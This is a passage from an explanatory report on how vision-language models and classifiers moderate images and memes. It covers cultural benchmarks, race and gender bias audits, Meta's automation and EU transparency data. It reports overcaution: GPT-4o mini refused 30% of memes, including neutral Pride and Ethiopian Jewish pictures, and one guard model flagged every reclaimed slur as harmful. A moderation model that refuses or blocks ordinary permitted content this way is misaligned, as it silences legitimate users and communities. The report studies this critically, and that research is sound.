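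### Approved, offensive or neutral

Moderators also need to recognise behaviour that a culture values. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, where the images in each pair differ in one meaningful detail. For example, a gift plate decorated with four fish is offensive in Japan because "four" sounds like "death" in Japanese, while a plate with three fish is neutral.

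Image generators made most of the pictures, and 7% of the pairs were real photographs. Three people from the relevant country judged each pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if a majority agreed on the labels. More than 60% of the candidate pairs failed this or another check. The researchers told the models the country and asked them to label each image as culturally significant (an approved custom), offensive or neutral. A model got credit for a pair only if it labeled both images correctly.

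Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 25.3% of pairs correct, followed by Qwen2.5-VL 7B with 23.0% and GPT-5.2 with 22.7%. Random guessing would get 11%.

The researchers identified three causes of failure by changing what the models received:

- **Perception.** Adding a written description of the picture raised the average score of the twelve main models from 18.5% to 27.5%. The models had apparently overlooked or misread details in the pictures.
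- **Connecting pictures with cultural knowledge.** Removing the picture and leaving only the description raised the average again, to 32.4%. Models seem to apply what they know about a custom more easily when they meet it in words.
- **Cultural judgement.** Even with descriptions alone, the best model got only 45.3% of pairs right. It either didn't know the custom or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

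These estimates are rough, as Yerukola and colleagues acknowledge. The descriptions were the prompts used to generate or retrieve the pictures, so they mentioned the important detail and left out most distractions. From the description "chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", a model can learn both what is in the picture and which detail to focus on. Some pictures may also have shown the detail less clearly than the prompt described it.

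To improve the models, the researchers built a training set of about 64,000 generated images. They took customs from a large collection of cultural statements from the web and removed any that matched the test. For each image, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of what it shows and how the culture regards it. The researchers then trained two Qwen3-VL models to produce this explanation before the label. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 14.9% of pairs to 27.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 19.6% to 26.7%. Both then scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable general model.

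The F1 scores for single images show where the gain came from. The second column gives the F1 score a system would get by always choosing that row's label, which is determined by how common the label is.

| Correct label | Always choosing it | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 4B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved custom | 56 | 59 | 67 | 60 | 61 |
| Offensive | 31 | 18 | 54 | 12 | 30 |
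| Neutral | 60 | 60 | 52 | 41 | 63 |

Training mainly improved the small model's scores for neutral and offensive behaviour and hardly changed its score for approved customs. Even after training, its score for offensive behaviour only matched that of a system that labels everything offensive. The researchers report that models detect approved customs much better than offensive behaviour, but part of that difference arises because approved customs were twice as common in the test.

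The gains were largest for countries in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where the small model improved by 15 to 25 points. Its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points. When the researchers trained the models on the same customs that appeared in the test, they scored at most about two points higher than when trained on other customs. Training on more customs is therefore unlikely to be enough. The models also need to get better at spotting the relevant detail in a picture and applying what they know to it.

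### Missing local harm and condemning local custom

The evidence that models miss local harm is fairly good. In *NORMVIZ*, where people from each country had confirmed the labels, GPT-5.2's F1 for offensive images was only 18. This means it missed more than four fifths of the offensive images, unless its own "offensive" labels were less accurate than random ones. *CuRSE-Bench* also found that knowledge of the right region raises a model's harm scores specifically for that region's scenes, but it is weaker evidence of how often a real moderator would miss such harm.

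A model that applies one country's standards in another can both miss hateful memes and flag acceptable ones. In *Multi3Hate*, American and Indian raters disagreed on 33% of the 300 memes, and the Indian raters labelled 9 percentage points more of them hateful. So 21% of the memes were hateful only to the Indian raters and 12% only to the American ones. If a platform in India used a model that copied the American labels exactly, it would miss about 63 memes that the Indian raters considered hateful and wrongly flag about 36 that they considered acceptable.

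Wang and colleagues measured the two errors directly. These are the rates with a plain English prompt for four of the languages:

| Memes | Gemini 2.5 Flash: acceptable memes flagged | Gemini 2.5 Flash: hateful memes missed | GPT-4o mini: acceptable memes flagged | GPT-4o mini: hateful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4% | 50% | 22% | 14% |
| Bengali | 6% | 70% | 18% | 50% |
| English | 22% | 52% | 45% | 30% |
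| Italian | 6% | 54% | 25% | 35% |

Gemini missed half or more of the hateful memes in all four languages, including English, so culture can explain only part of the problem. Both models missed the most in Bengali. Neither model flagged acceptable Arabic or Bengali memes more often than English ones, so this comparison doesn't support the claim that models treat other cultures more harshly. But different teams collected and labelled the sets, and the English memes may be harder.

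Changing the prompt could reverse which error was more common. With Arabic instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 57% of acceptable Arabic memes and missed 7% of hateful ones. With examples added to the prompt, it flagged 10% of acceptable memes and missed 36% of hateful ones. The researchers suggest that sensitive words in Arabic had triggered the extra flags.

For English memes, the "English" and "local-language" prompts were the same, and GPT-4o mini's F1 was identical in both columns of results. Yet its published rate of wrongly flagged English memes was 45% in one column and 29% in the other. The study doesn't explain the difference, so a similar gap between the two prompts in another language may not mean much.

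There is much less evidence that models condemn local customs. A harmless meme is not a custom, and the quarrel meme is a single case. *NORMVIZ* could help test this because it has thousands of pictures of behaviour that local people approve of, but its published scores don't separate calling an approved custom neutral from calling it offensive. Only the second mistake could lead a moderator to remove a picture. Publishing how often each model made each mistake in each country would provide much of the missing evidence.

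Jang and colleagues found a related tendency to overestimate harm when they rescored an older safety benchmark. The culture-blind judge gave requests for health advice an average harm score of 6.8, while judges with regional knowledge gave them 3.2 to 4.1. For legal advice, the scores were 6.2 and 3.8 to 4.4. A judge without cultural context can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. The North American judge's scores were as low as the South Asian judge's, however, so the overestimates did not come from imposing one region's standards on another.

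A direct test would use real photographs of practices that are ordinary in one place but likely to alarm a moderator elsewhere, such as ceremonial nudity, ritual animal slaughter or displaying a dead relative before burial. People from each community would confirm that the pictures are acceptable, and researchers would count how often models flag them under a policy that allows them. The test would also need similar pictures of banned content, to catch models that flag nothing.

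### When a country stands for a culture

*Multi3Hate* and *NORMVIZ* treat each country as one culture. This makes it easy to recruit raters and compare results, and platforms often set their rules by country too. But India has thousands of ethnic and tribal groups, and *Multi3Hate* represents it with 66 people who judged memes in Hindi. Of these raters, 61% were Hindu, 21% were Muslim, and 94% had a university degree. People with less education, or whose first language is Tamil or Bengali, might have judged the memes about religion quite differently.

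The way researchers choose raters and pictures can make a country look more uniform than it is. Bui and colleagues accepted only people who said they belonged to a single culture, which excludes many children of immigrants. Even so, inter-rater agreement within each country was only 0.39 to 0.47. Yerukola and colleagues sometimes recruited by ethnicity as well as country, and they discarded pictures on which raters reached no majority, which may be the ones people in a country disagree about most.

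Some of the apparent cultural differences between countries could also come from the age or education of the people who signed up as raters. About a third of the American raters in *Multi3Hate* were 40 or older, compared with 1% of the Mexicans and 9% of the Chinese. Just over half of the Americans had a degree, compared with more than 90% of the Indians and Chinese. Age made almost no difference to how people in the US and UK rated generated pictures, but nobody has shown that this holds for memes in China.

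Grouping countries into larger regions makes the problem worse. In *CuRSE-Bench*, "South Asia" includes Vietnam and Thailand, while Pakistan belongs to the "Middle East" because the researchers grouped that region largely by religion. China supplies 71% of the East Asian scenes. Within the Middle East, the gap between the regional and culture-blind judges was 1.08 for scenes from the wider Islamic grouping and 0.30 for scenes tied to particular countries, so the regional average describes neither very well.

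The national results also don't divide neatly into Western and non-Western countries. In *NORMVIZ*, 17 of the 21 models scored below their own average on Kenya and India. But 15 did so on the United States, the same number as on China, Peru and Vietnam, while Egypt and Brazil were among the easiest countries. The United States had only 92 pairs, so its result is uncertain. Even so, a platform can't rely on whether a country is Western to predict how well a model will do there.

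Grouping raters by country can also hide errors that affect minorities within it. If the dancer belongs to a small Indigenous group, raters from the national majority may know as little about the ceremony as foreigners do. A model that matched those raters perfectly would look culturally accurate for the country but could still flag the photograph. Researchers could check for this by recruiting two panels within a country, such as one from the majority and one from the community pictured, and reporting how well the model matches each.

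## Experiments that change who posts or who is pictured

A model that flags more pictures of women than of men may be biased, or the women in those pictures may be wearing less. Flag counts alone can't separate these explanations, but a controlled audit can, by changing one feature of a post, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the model's decisions.

### Changing one feature at a time

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers edit each of 1,000 beach photographs to make two versions, one with a woman and one with a man, keeping the pose, background and clothing the same. A model then judges all 2,000 pictures.

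| | Man's version flagged | Man's version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version flagged | 30 | 32 |
| Woman's version passed | 8 | 930 |

The model flags 62 pictures of women and 38 of men. It makes the same decision on both pictures in 960 of the 1,000 pairs, so the gap comes from the other 40. In 32 of those it flags only the woman, and in 8 only the man. The effect of changing the person's sex is (32 − 8) ÷ 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. If sex made no difference, the 40 pairs would split about 20 to 20, with a standard deviation of √40 ÷ 2, or about 3.2. A split of 32 to 8 is nearly four standard deviations from even, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

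The method works only if the edit changes nothing else. If the editing software also smooths the women's skin, the audit measures the effect of smooth skin too.

A conjoint experiment varies several features at random and measures the effect of each on a decision. Because of the randomization, posts by Black and White authors have, on average, the same mix of topics, swear words and likes, so any difference in how often a model picks them is an effect of the author's race. Researchers can also use the same data to test whether that effect is larger for some kinds of post than for others.

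### The author's race and reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often as a sign of friendship or pride. Whether the word is an attack can depend on who says it, so reclaimed slurs are a good test of how a model uses an author's identity. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Davidson (2025) ran conjoint experiments on several VLMs and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people.

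The posts were pictures that looked like screenshots from X, each with a profile photograph, a name and a text. A companion paper by Davidson (2025), *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, lists what varied:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Offensive term | None, a general insult, a sexist slur, a homophobic slur, a racist slur against Black people, the reclaimed spelling of that slur, a slur against White people |
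| Author | Black woman, Black man, White woman, White man or anonymous, with ten profiles of each |
| Topic | Sports, politics, entertainment, work or everyday life, with ten texts on each |
| Swearing | With or without |
| Reply from another user | None, agreeing or disagreeing |
| Likes | 0 to 5, or 25 to 50 |

Multiplying the options gives 7 × 50 × 50 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 different posts. The faces were computer-generated, and people in an earlier survey had strongly associated the first names with a race and gender.

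The participants were American adults, with extra Black and LGBT+ people so that groups often targeted by hate speech were well represented. They saw random pairs of posts, nearly 30,000 in all, along with a short policy from X that bans attacks on people based on race, sexual orientation and similar characteristics. For each pair, they chose the post more likely to break the policy.

The larger, more advanced models took context into account, and their decisions closely matched people's. But Davidson also found pervasive biases linked to demographics and to particular words, especially in smaller models. An earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* (Davidson, 2024), tested only OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the poster's race mattered particularly when the model judged racist language and reclaimed slurs.

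Prompts could make the models more sensitive to context but could not eliminate that sensitivity. A platform that doesn't want the author's race to count therefore can't rely on an instruction to ignore it. Hiding the author's identity would be more direct. The study's public code, Davidson's *multimodal-llms-for-content-moderation-replication*, can generate versions of the posts without a face or without a name. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o's decisions varied significantly less with context when the posts had only a face or only a name.

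A drawback of the pairwise design is that a participant or model has to choose one post even if both break the policy or neither does. For the companion paper, Davidson gave the same pairs to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. When both posts contained the same offensive term, or neither contained one, people took 4.5 seconds longer to decide, about 40% of the median time, and the models wrote much more reasoning. When the two posts were equally offensive, Gemini typically identified both as violations in its reasoning and then turned to other features, sometimes including the author's identity, the topic or the number of likes.

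The policy doesn't mention likes, but the model had to choose one post even when both were equal under the policy. The experiment can therefore exaggerate the importance of a feature. If the author's race raised a post's score from 0.90 to 0.91, the model might pick that post every time, although a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both. Showing the model one post at a time and recording whether it flagged each one would avoid this problem.

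Davidson suggests that a platform could send posts to a human reviewer when the model's reasoning is unusually long, since the length tracks how hard people find a case.

### Using identity or discriminating by it

One can read these results as good news. The policy in the experiment bans attacks on people because of their race. A Black man who greets a friend with the reclaimed word isn't attacking anyone, while a White stranger who calls him the same word may well be. A model that ignored the author would have to treat the two posts alike, so it would either remove the greeting or leave up the insult.

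The results also show unequal treatment by race. Two users post the same words, and the platform removes one post because of its author's skin colour. The author can't do anything about that and probably never learns why.

The model also has to guess the author's race. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, asked four open models to name the race of people in 597 high-quality portraits. Depending on the model, they correctly identified 76% to 99% of the Black people but only 7% to 32% of the Latin people. At 76%, a model would deny about a quarter of Black users an exception meant for them. Models would probably do worse on real profile pictures, which are often blurry or don't show a person. Someone who copied a Black person's photograph could also get the exception.

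A conjoint experiment can help separate attention to meaning from plain bias, as these invented figures illustrate. Each is the share of comparisons in which a model picks a post as the worse one.

| Author | No offensive term | General insult | Reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 45% | 40% |
| White | 12% | 38% | 65% |

The 25-point gap for the reclaimed slur could be justified, because the word can mean different things from different speakers. But calling someone an idiot means much the same whoever says it, so that reason doesn't justify the 7-point gap for the general insult. Davidson's results appear to contain both effects, so each reading is partly right. A platform should want only the first, and the finding about prompts suggests that prompting alone can't achieve this.

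Agreement with human judges doesn't show that a model is fair, either. The 1,854 participants were all Americans, and a model that matched them perfectly would copy any prejudice they shared. Members of a group that reclaimed a word are probably better judges of how the group uses it.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used judges of this kind, but only for text. They tested nine systems on 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author was also a member. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses.

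The systems agreed poorly with the community, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero. With only 100 posts, a score slightly below zero can't be distinguished from chance. WildGuard, a guard model built for conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, and it appears to do much better in Davidson's. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that Davidson's posts showed who was speaking. The community judges could assume that the author belonged to their community, but a guard model given only the text isn't told who the author is. This supports using the speaker's identity in moderation, since even a good judge may be unable to tell a greeting from an insult by the words alone.

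Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts, which helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. For ShieldGemma, an older text-only relative of ShieldGemma 2, they added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average score it gave fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the sentence seems to have helped the model tell them apart a little, although Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to a uniform drop in scores rather than better discrimination. The lower scores for derogatory uses also mean that the model would miss some real insults.

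How a model learns someone's race may also matter. Kamruzzaman and Kim found larger racial gaps when the prompt named a race in words than when it included a face. Models more often rated a text "very offensive" when the prompt said "Black man" or "Black woman". However, the prompts asked how that person would rate the text, so they varied an imagined reader, not the author. Some of the gap could reflect real differences, since Black raters also gave generated pictures higher harm scores than White raters did. But adding demographic details rarely brought the models' answers closer to those of real raters from each group, so stereotyping is the likelier explanation for much of the gap.

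### Photographs of women and men

The Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023) describes the best-known test of how moderation software treats pictured people, which was run before platforms used VLMs widely. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through tools that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold to other businesses. The tools returned scores or labels for nudity and "raciness", meaning how sexually suggestive a picture is.

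Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96% and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. It classified a US National Cancer Institute photograph of a breast examination as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's tool labelled the same photograph "explicit nudity". But the journalists chose which examples to publish, and the two underwear pictures may have differed in pose, lighting and much else.

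One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, ran a better controlled test on himself. A photo of him in long trousers with a bare chest got a raciness score below 22%. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and it was 99% when the bra was next to him. Every photo showed the same man, so the score depended on an item of clothing associated with women, not on a woman's body. A test on one person can't show how common this effect is, but it isolates a cause that the underwear pictures could not.

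Microsoft disputed the charge of bias. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told the Guardian that initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, counted false positives on a larger scale. They tested three free classifiers that AI researchers had used to remove pornographic or otherwise unsuitable images from training data or to block them in generated output. The first, NSFW-CNN, was a conventional image classifier, the second was a small classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, and the third compared those vectors with 17 undisclosed descriptions of unsafe content. The team ran all three on about 11,000 captioned photographs from the web and a similar number from MSCOCO, a standard research collection. They treated all the photographs as acceptable,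 so every flag counted as an error.

| Classifier | Web photos: women flagged | Web photos: men flagged | MSCOCO: women flagged | MSCOCO: men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Trained on CLIP vectors | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP with descriptions | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The classifier trained on CLIP vectors flagged women 28 times as often as men in the web photographs and six times as often in MSCOCO. The women and men appeared in different photographs, so clothing and pose may explain part of the gap. The large difference between the two collections suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on which pictures are used.

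The researchers found some evidence that the women themselves triggered the flags. They hid random parts of a picture and recorded how the score changed, to see which parts it depended on. For the classifier trained on CLIP vectors, the important part was usually the face. In one picture the score depended mainly on a woman's face, although a man beside her was showing much more skin. The classifier that used descriptions had other problems, such as flagging sausages and the holes in doughnuts.

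All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. In the web photographs, the classifier trained on CLIP vectors flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. Leu and colleagues urge caution because the collection had eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. Their failure to separate skin tone from gender or clothing is a bigger problem. If a larger share of the lighter-skinned people were women, the bias against women would by itself produce a difference by skin tone.

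Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) used the same web photographs to test VLMs that give a written reason with each decision. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women, so the older classifiers' bias against women doesn't carry over to every VLM. Because all the models judged the same photographs, the content of the pictures can't fully explain why the models leaned in opposite directions. Models that reasoned before deciding were not consistently less biased.

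### Skin tone, body size, dress and couples

Audits of current VLMs by skin tone, body size, dress or the sex of a couple seem to be rare, and much of the existing work only records concerns. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants considered a hypothetical model that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They feared that it would link queerness with sexual deviancy and remove pictures of drag performers and transgender creators regardless of context. They also pointed out that such removals could isolate young people whose only queer community is online. Nobody in the workshop tested a model, but these concerns are good reasons to do so.

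Research on body size is at a similar stage. A talk in the October 2026 programme of IDWSDS (2026), a data science conference, cites earlier findings that platforms disproportionately censor plus-size bodies, particularly women's. It adds that scholars lack tools to detect when a model objectifies a body instead of just describing it.

Researchers could test all of these features with edited pairs of photographs, such as a kiss between two men and the same kiss between a man and a woman, or one swimmer in a bikini and in a full-body swimsuit. They would also need a policy for how to treat each picture. A rule against visible buttocks may justify different decisions about the two swimsuits, but no ordinary nudity rule justifies treating the two kisses differently.

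Body size is harder to test fairly because the same bikini covers a smaller share of a larger body. A model that responds to the amount of visible skin would flag larger women more often, even if their weight had no separate effect. Their photos would still be removed more often. Researchers could also compare larger and smaller women in clothes that cover the same share of the body, to find out how much of the gap comes from visible skin.

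### Refusals that come before the reasoning

Sometimes a general model gives no verdict. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge. They prompted it to describe the image, explain the text, consider the two together and then decide whether the meme was hateful. The model answered with a generic refusal for 144 of the 487 memes with usable results, or 30%.

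To find the cause, the researchers resent the picture from each refused meme without the separate text and asked for an analysis. The model refused 72 of these pictures and accepted the other 72. The researchers conclude that separate filters for images and text had each caused half of the refusals, and had acted before the model could process the context.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. If the model refuses a picture without its text, the picture alone is enough to cause a refusal. But the researchers never sent the text alone. They inferred that the text had caused the other 72 refusals because the picture alone had not. The model may have refused some of those memes because of the combination of picture and text, which a model that considers context should detect. The experiment also can't show whether the refusals came from a separate filter or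 from behavior the model learned in training. The researchers did not report repeating the requests to check whether the same picture always got the same response.

The model unhelpfully refused one neutral picture of a Pride parade and another of Ethiopian Jews. Selvanayagam and Kurti suggest that it had learned to associate these groups with harmful content. That is possible, but two pictures are weak evidence. A controlled test would compare the Pride parade with a similar street parade of another kind. Several other refused pictures showed famous people, such as Leonardo DiCaprio, so the model may sometimes have been refusing to discuss a recognisable person.

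The effect on a platform depends on how its software handles a refusal. The researchers counted every refusal as a verdict of "hateful", assuming that the filters respond to hate. A platform that did the same would remove the Pride picture, while one that treated refusals as "no violation found" would leave up some of the worst memes. Sending refusals to human reviewers avoids both errors, but at a 30% refusal rate that would be a lot of work. Newer models may refuse much less often, and none of the open models refused anything on ModerationBench.

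Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Refusal as silence* (2026) kept the picture and the task the same and changed only the gender identity that the user stated to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision model. It reports that the model's responses differed by stated gender identity. The task was to classify people's gender. A model may be unusually cautious with transgender users on that task, so the result may not extend to moderation.

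### From one model's decisions to a platform's

An audit of one model may not show how another would judge the same content. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared how seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's moderation service, judged hate speech in text. According to the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, they built 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes with a call for hostility or harm. They found that the outcome depends fundamentally on which system a platform chooses. Fasching adds that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use, so outsiders may not know which one to audit.

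Artificial posts also don't show how often a problem arises. In Davidson's experiment, six out of seven posts contained an insult or slur, because the design included every combination equally often. A model might wrongly flag an extra 25% of reclaimed slurs and an extra 1% of photographs of women. If a million posts include ten reclaimed slurs and 100,000 photographs of women, the first bias causes two or three wrongful flags and the second causes 1,000. The smaller bias does more damage overall, but the larger one could drive a small community off the platform if it affects the same few people every week.

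Auditing a whole platform is harder still, because a model's score is only one influence on what happens to a post. The Guardian tested LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, by posting two pictures. The picture of two women in underwear got eight views in an hour, and the picture of two men got 655. The journalists suspected that LinkedIn had quietly reduced the first post's reach because of a biased score.

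That would fit the scores from Microsoft's tool, but two posts can't establish it. Timing and early reactions from a few readers can also affect how widely a post spreads. LinkedIn said it combined automated checks with human review and reports from members, and the journalists did not show that it used the tool they had tested. In a stronger experiment, researchers would publish many matched pairs of posts from many accounts in random order, and record views, warnings, removals and appeal results. Even then, they could usually measure only the combined effect of the system, unless the platform told them which part made each decision.

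## What deployed systems and disputed removals show

Platforms publish some figures about their moderation decisions. These figures cover huge numbers of posts but give little detail about any of them. Users have also publicly disputed some removals, which has produced detailed accounts of what went wrong in a very small number of cases.

### Meta's change to language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years. The rules would stay the same. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta had built the new tools on large language models and would rely less on outside firms for human review.

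Most of the early test results Meta reported were about fraud. For example, the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The result closest to image moderation was about adults soliciting sex. The systems found twice as many of these violations as Meta's review teams did, and their mistake rate was more than 60% lower. Meta promised to deploy the systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals from users whose accounts were disabled.

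By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Both figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Hash matching and older classifiers already handled many posts without a reviewer, so the first figure doesn't mean that language models now make half of all Meta's moderation decisions.

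heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds two details from the same report. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned the reviewers' habits along with the rules. Meta had also been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Fasching and Lelkes found that verdicts on hate speech depend heavily on which system makes them, so a switch like this could change which posts stay up without any change in the rules. Running both models on the same posts would show how much it did.

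### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta told the Guardian that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and find 10% more actual violations, according to Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. These averages are Meta's main evidence for the systems.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly and 100 wrongly. Finding 10% more violations would raise correct removals to 990. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the number of wrongful removals, they fall to 87. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%, but their number falls only to 94. Either result would be a modest improvement.

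A bigger gap in the claim is that Meta doesn't say who decided which verdicts were mistakes. If experts judged each post carefully without knowing who had made the first decision, the comparison is informative. If ordinary reviewers supplied the answers, a model trained on similar reviewers' decisions had an advantage. The test can also only measure how well decisions fit Meta's rules. A model that removed the cousin's photograph of the bare-breasted dancer would be marked correct, because the public rule has no exception for ceremonies.

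The averages could also hide worse results for some users. For example, if human reviewers made 80 mistakes on posts in English and 20 on posts in other languages, and the models made 60 and 27, total mistakes would fall by 13%, from 100 to 87, while mistakes outside English would rise by 35%. Meta published no breakdown by language or country with its claim. It said that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but not how accurate they are in those languages.

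In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation models handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Employees had made similar complaints in June. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider said the models still remove harmless content or quietly hide it, and heise reports complaints that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

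A few unnamed employees can't establish an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may be inclined to notice failures. But they can see mistakes that outsiders can't. Their complaints and Meta's averages could both be accurate, as in the invented example.

Meta's figures on nudity are better evidence about images. Nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models used "to close enforcement gaps". There is no sign that wrongful removals rose overall. Meta's precision in the third quarter of 2025 was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. By mid-2026 it was about the same on Facebook and higher on Instagram. But these figures combine every rule, so they might not reveal a rise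 in wrongly removed breastfeeding pictures.

In March, Meta also said it had begun using AI to help estimate how much violating content people view, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models both remove nudity and measure what remains, the statistics will also omit any kind of picture that all the models miss. Human reviewers could check for this by labelling a random sample without seeing the models' labels.

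### Europe's record of decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their moderation decisions and send each explanation, called a statement of reasons, to a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recorded 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months of 2026 and listed 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

That percentage is weak evidence about pictures on social media. Maynard, who examined the data for a personal blog, found that Google Shopping supplies the large majority of statements, and nearly all of those concern product listings.

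*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers only the eight largest social media platforms, which sent 630 million statements to the database in the second half of 2025. It found that these statements often conflicted with the reports the platforms must publish about their moderation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, although it made them almost instantly. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. The database therefore can't reliably show even how much each platform automates its moderation.

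The platforms' reports must also state how accurate their automated systems are. These are some of the figures for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

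Facebook's accuracy of 100% is compatible with a recall of 52% because violations are so rare that missing half of them barely lowers accuracy. The company seems to have rounded the result up.

The recall figures are harder to believe. X's system supposedly finds 99% of violations and YouTube's almost none. Outside researchers who labelled random Bluesky posts put that platform's recall at 12%. The companies may be using very different definitions, such as counting only violations they eventually found. A platform that reports low recall might be measuring it more honestly than the others, so the table is a poor guide to which system works best.

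Facebook and Instagram reported error rates for all 24 official EU languages, as the law requires. These figures predate most of Meta's switch to language models and don't cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, but they show that the company can break down its error rates by language.

Error rates broken down by language are less useful for images than for text, because a system can misjudge a photograph of a ceremony in the same way whatever language its caption is in. Pinterest gave no breakdown by language, which Trujillo and colleagues attribute to the visual nature of its content. Snapchat gave results by country because it often can't assign a language to what users post. Error rates by type of image and by the community shown would be more useful.

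Nobody can calculate those rates from the EU database, because it describes decisions but doesn't include the pictures. Even bodies that review individual disputes have trouble getting the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) reports that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the material the Centre needs to review their decisions.

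### Where people agree on the standard

Almost everyone thinks platforms should remove images of child sexual abuse, so developers of detection software don't have to choose between conflicting cultural standards on whether such images are acceptable. They still have to decide how to handle uncertain cases.

OpenAI announced a detection tool of this kind on 16 November 2026. It scores a picture's visual features, so unlike hash matching it can find new images. It separately estimates whether the picture is AI-generated. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children helped train and evaluate the tool, which vetted organisations can use for free.

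AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that, in a first evaluation on images people had uploaded to ChatGPT, the tool cut the number of images sent to human reviewers by 48% and found nearly as many abuse images as before. The share of reviewed images that showed abuse roughly doubled. For example, if reviewers used to receive 1,000 images, 100 of which showed abuse, they would now receive 520, including nearly 100 that showed abuse, and the share would rise from 10% to about 19%.

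The result is useful because reviewers don't have to look at the images removed from the queue. But the evaluation compared the tool with OpenAI's earlier process, so it doesn't show how many abuse images both missed. The results may also differ on a service where people post other kinds of pictures.

OpenAI says that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse and that people with expertise must review it. Even when people agree on the standard, judging an image requires context. A parent's photograph of a rash, taken for a doctor, may look much like one made for a sexual purpose. A mistake could leave a child in danger or lead to a police report about an innocent parent.

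### Five disputed removals

These five cases led to public rulings or apologies of some kind. All of them began before Meta started testing its newer language-model systems.

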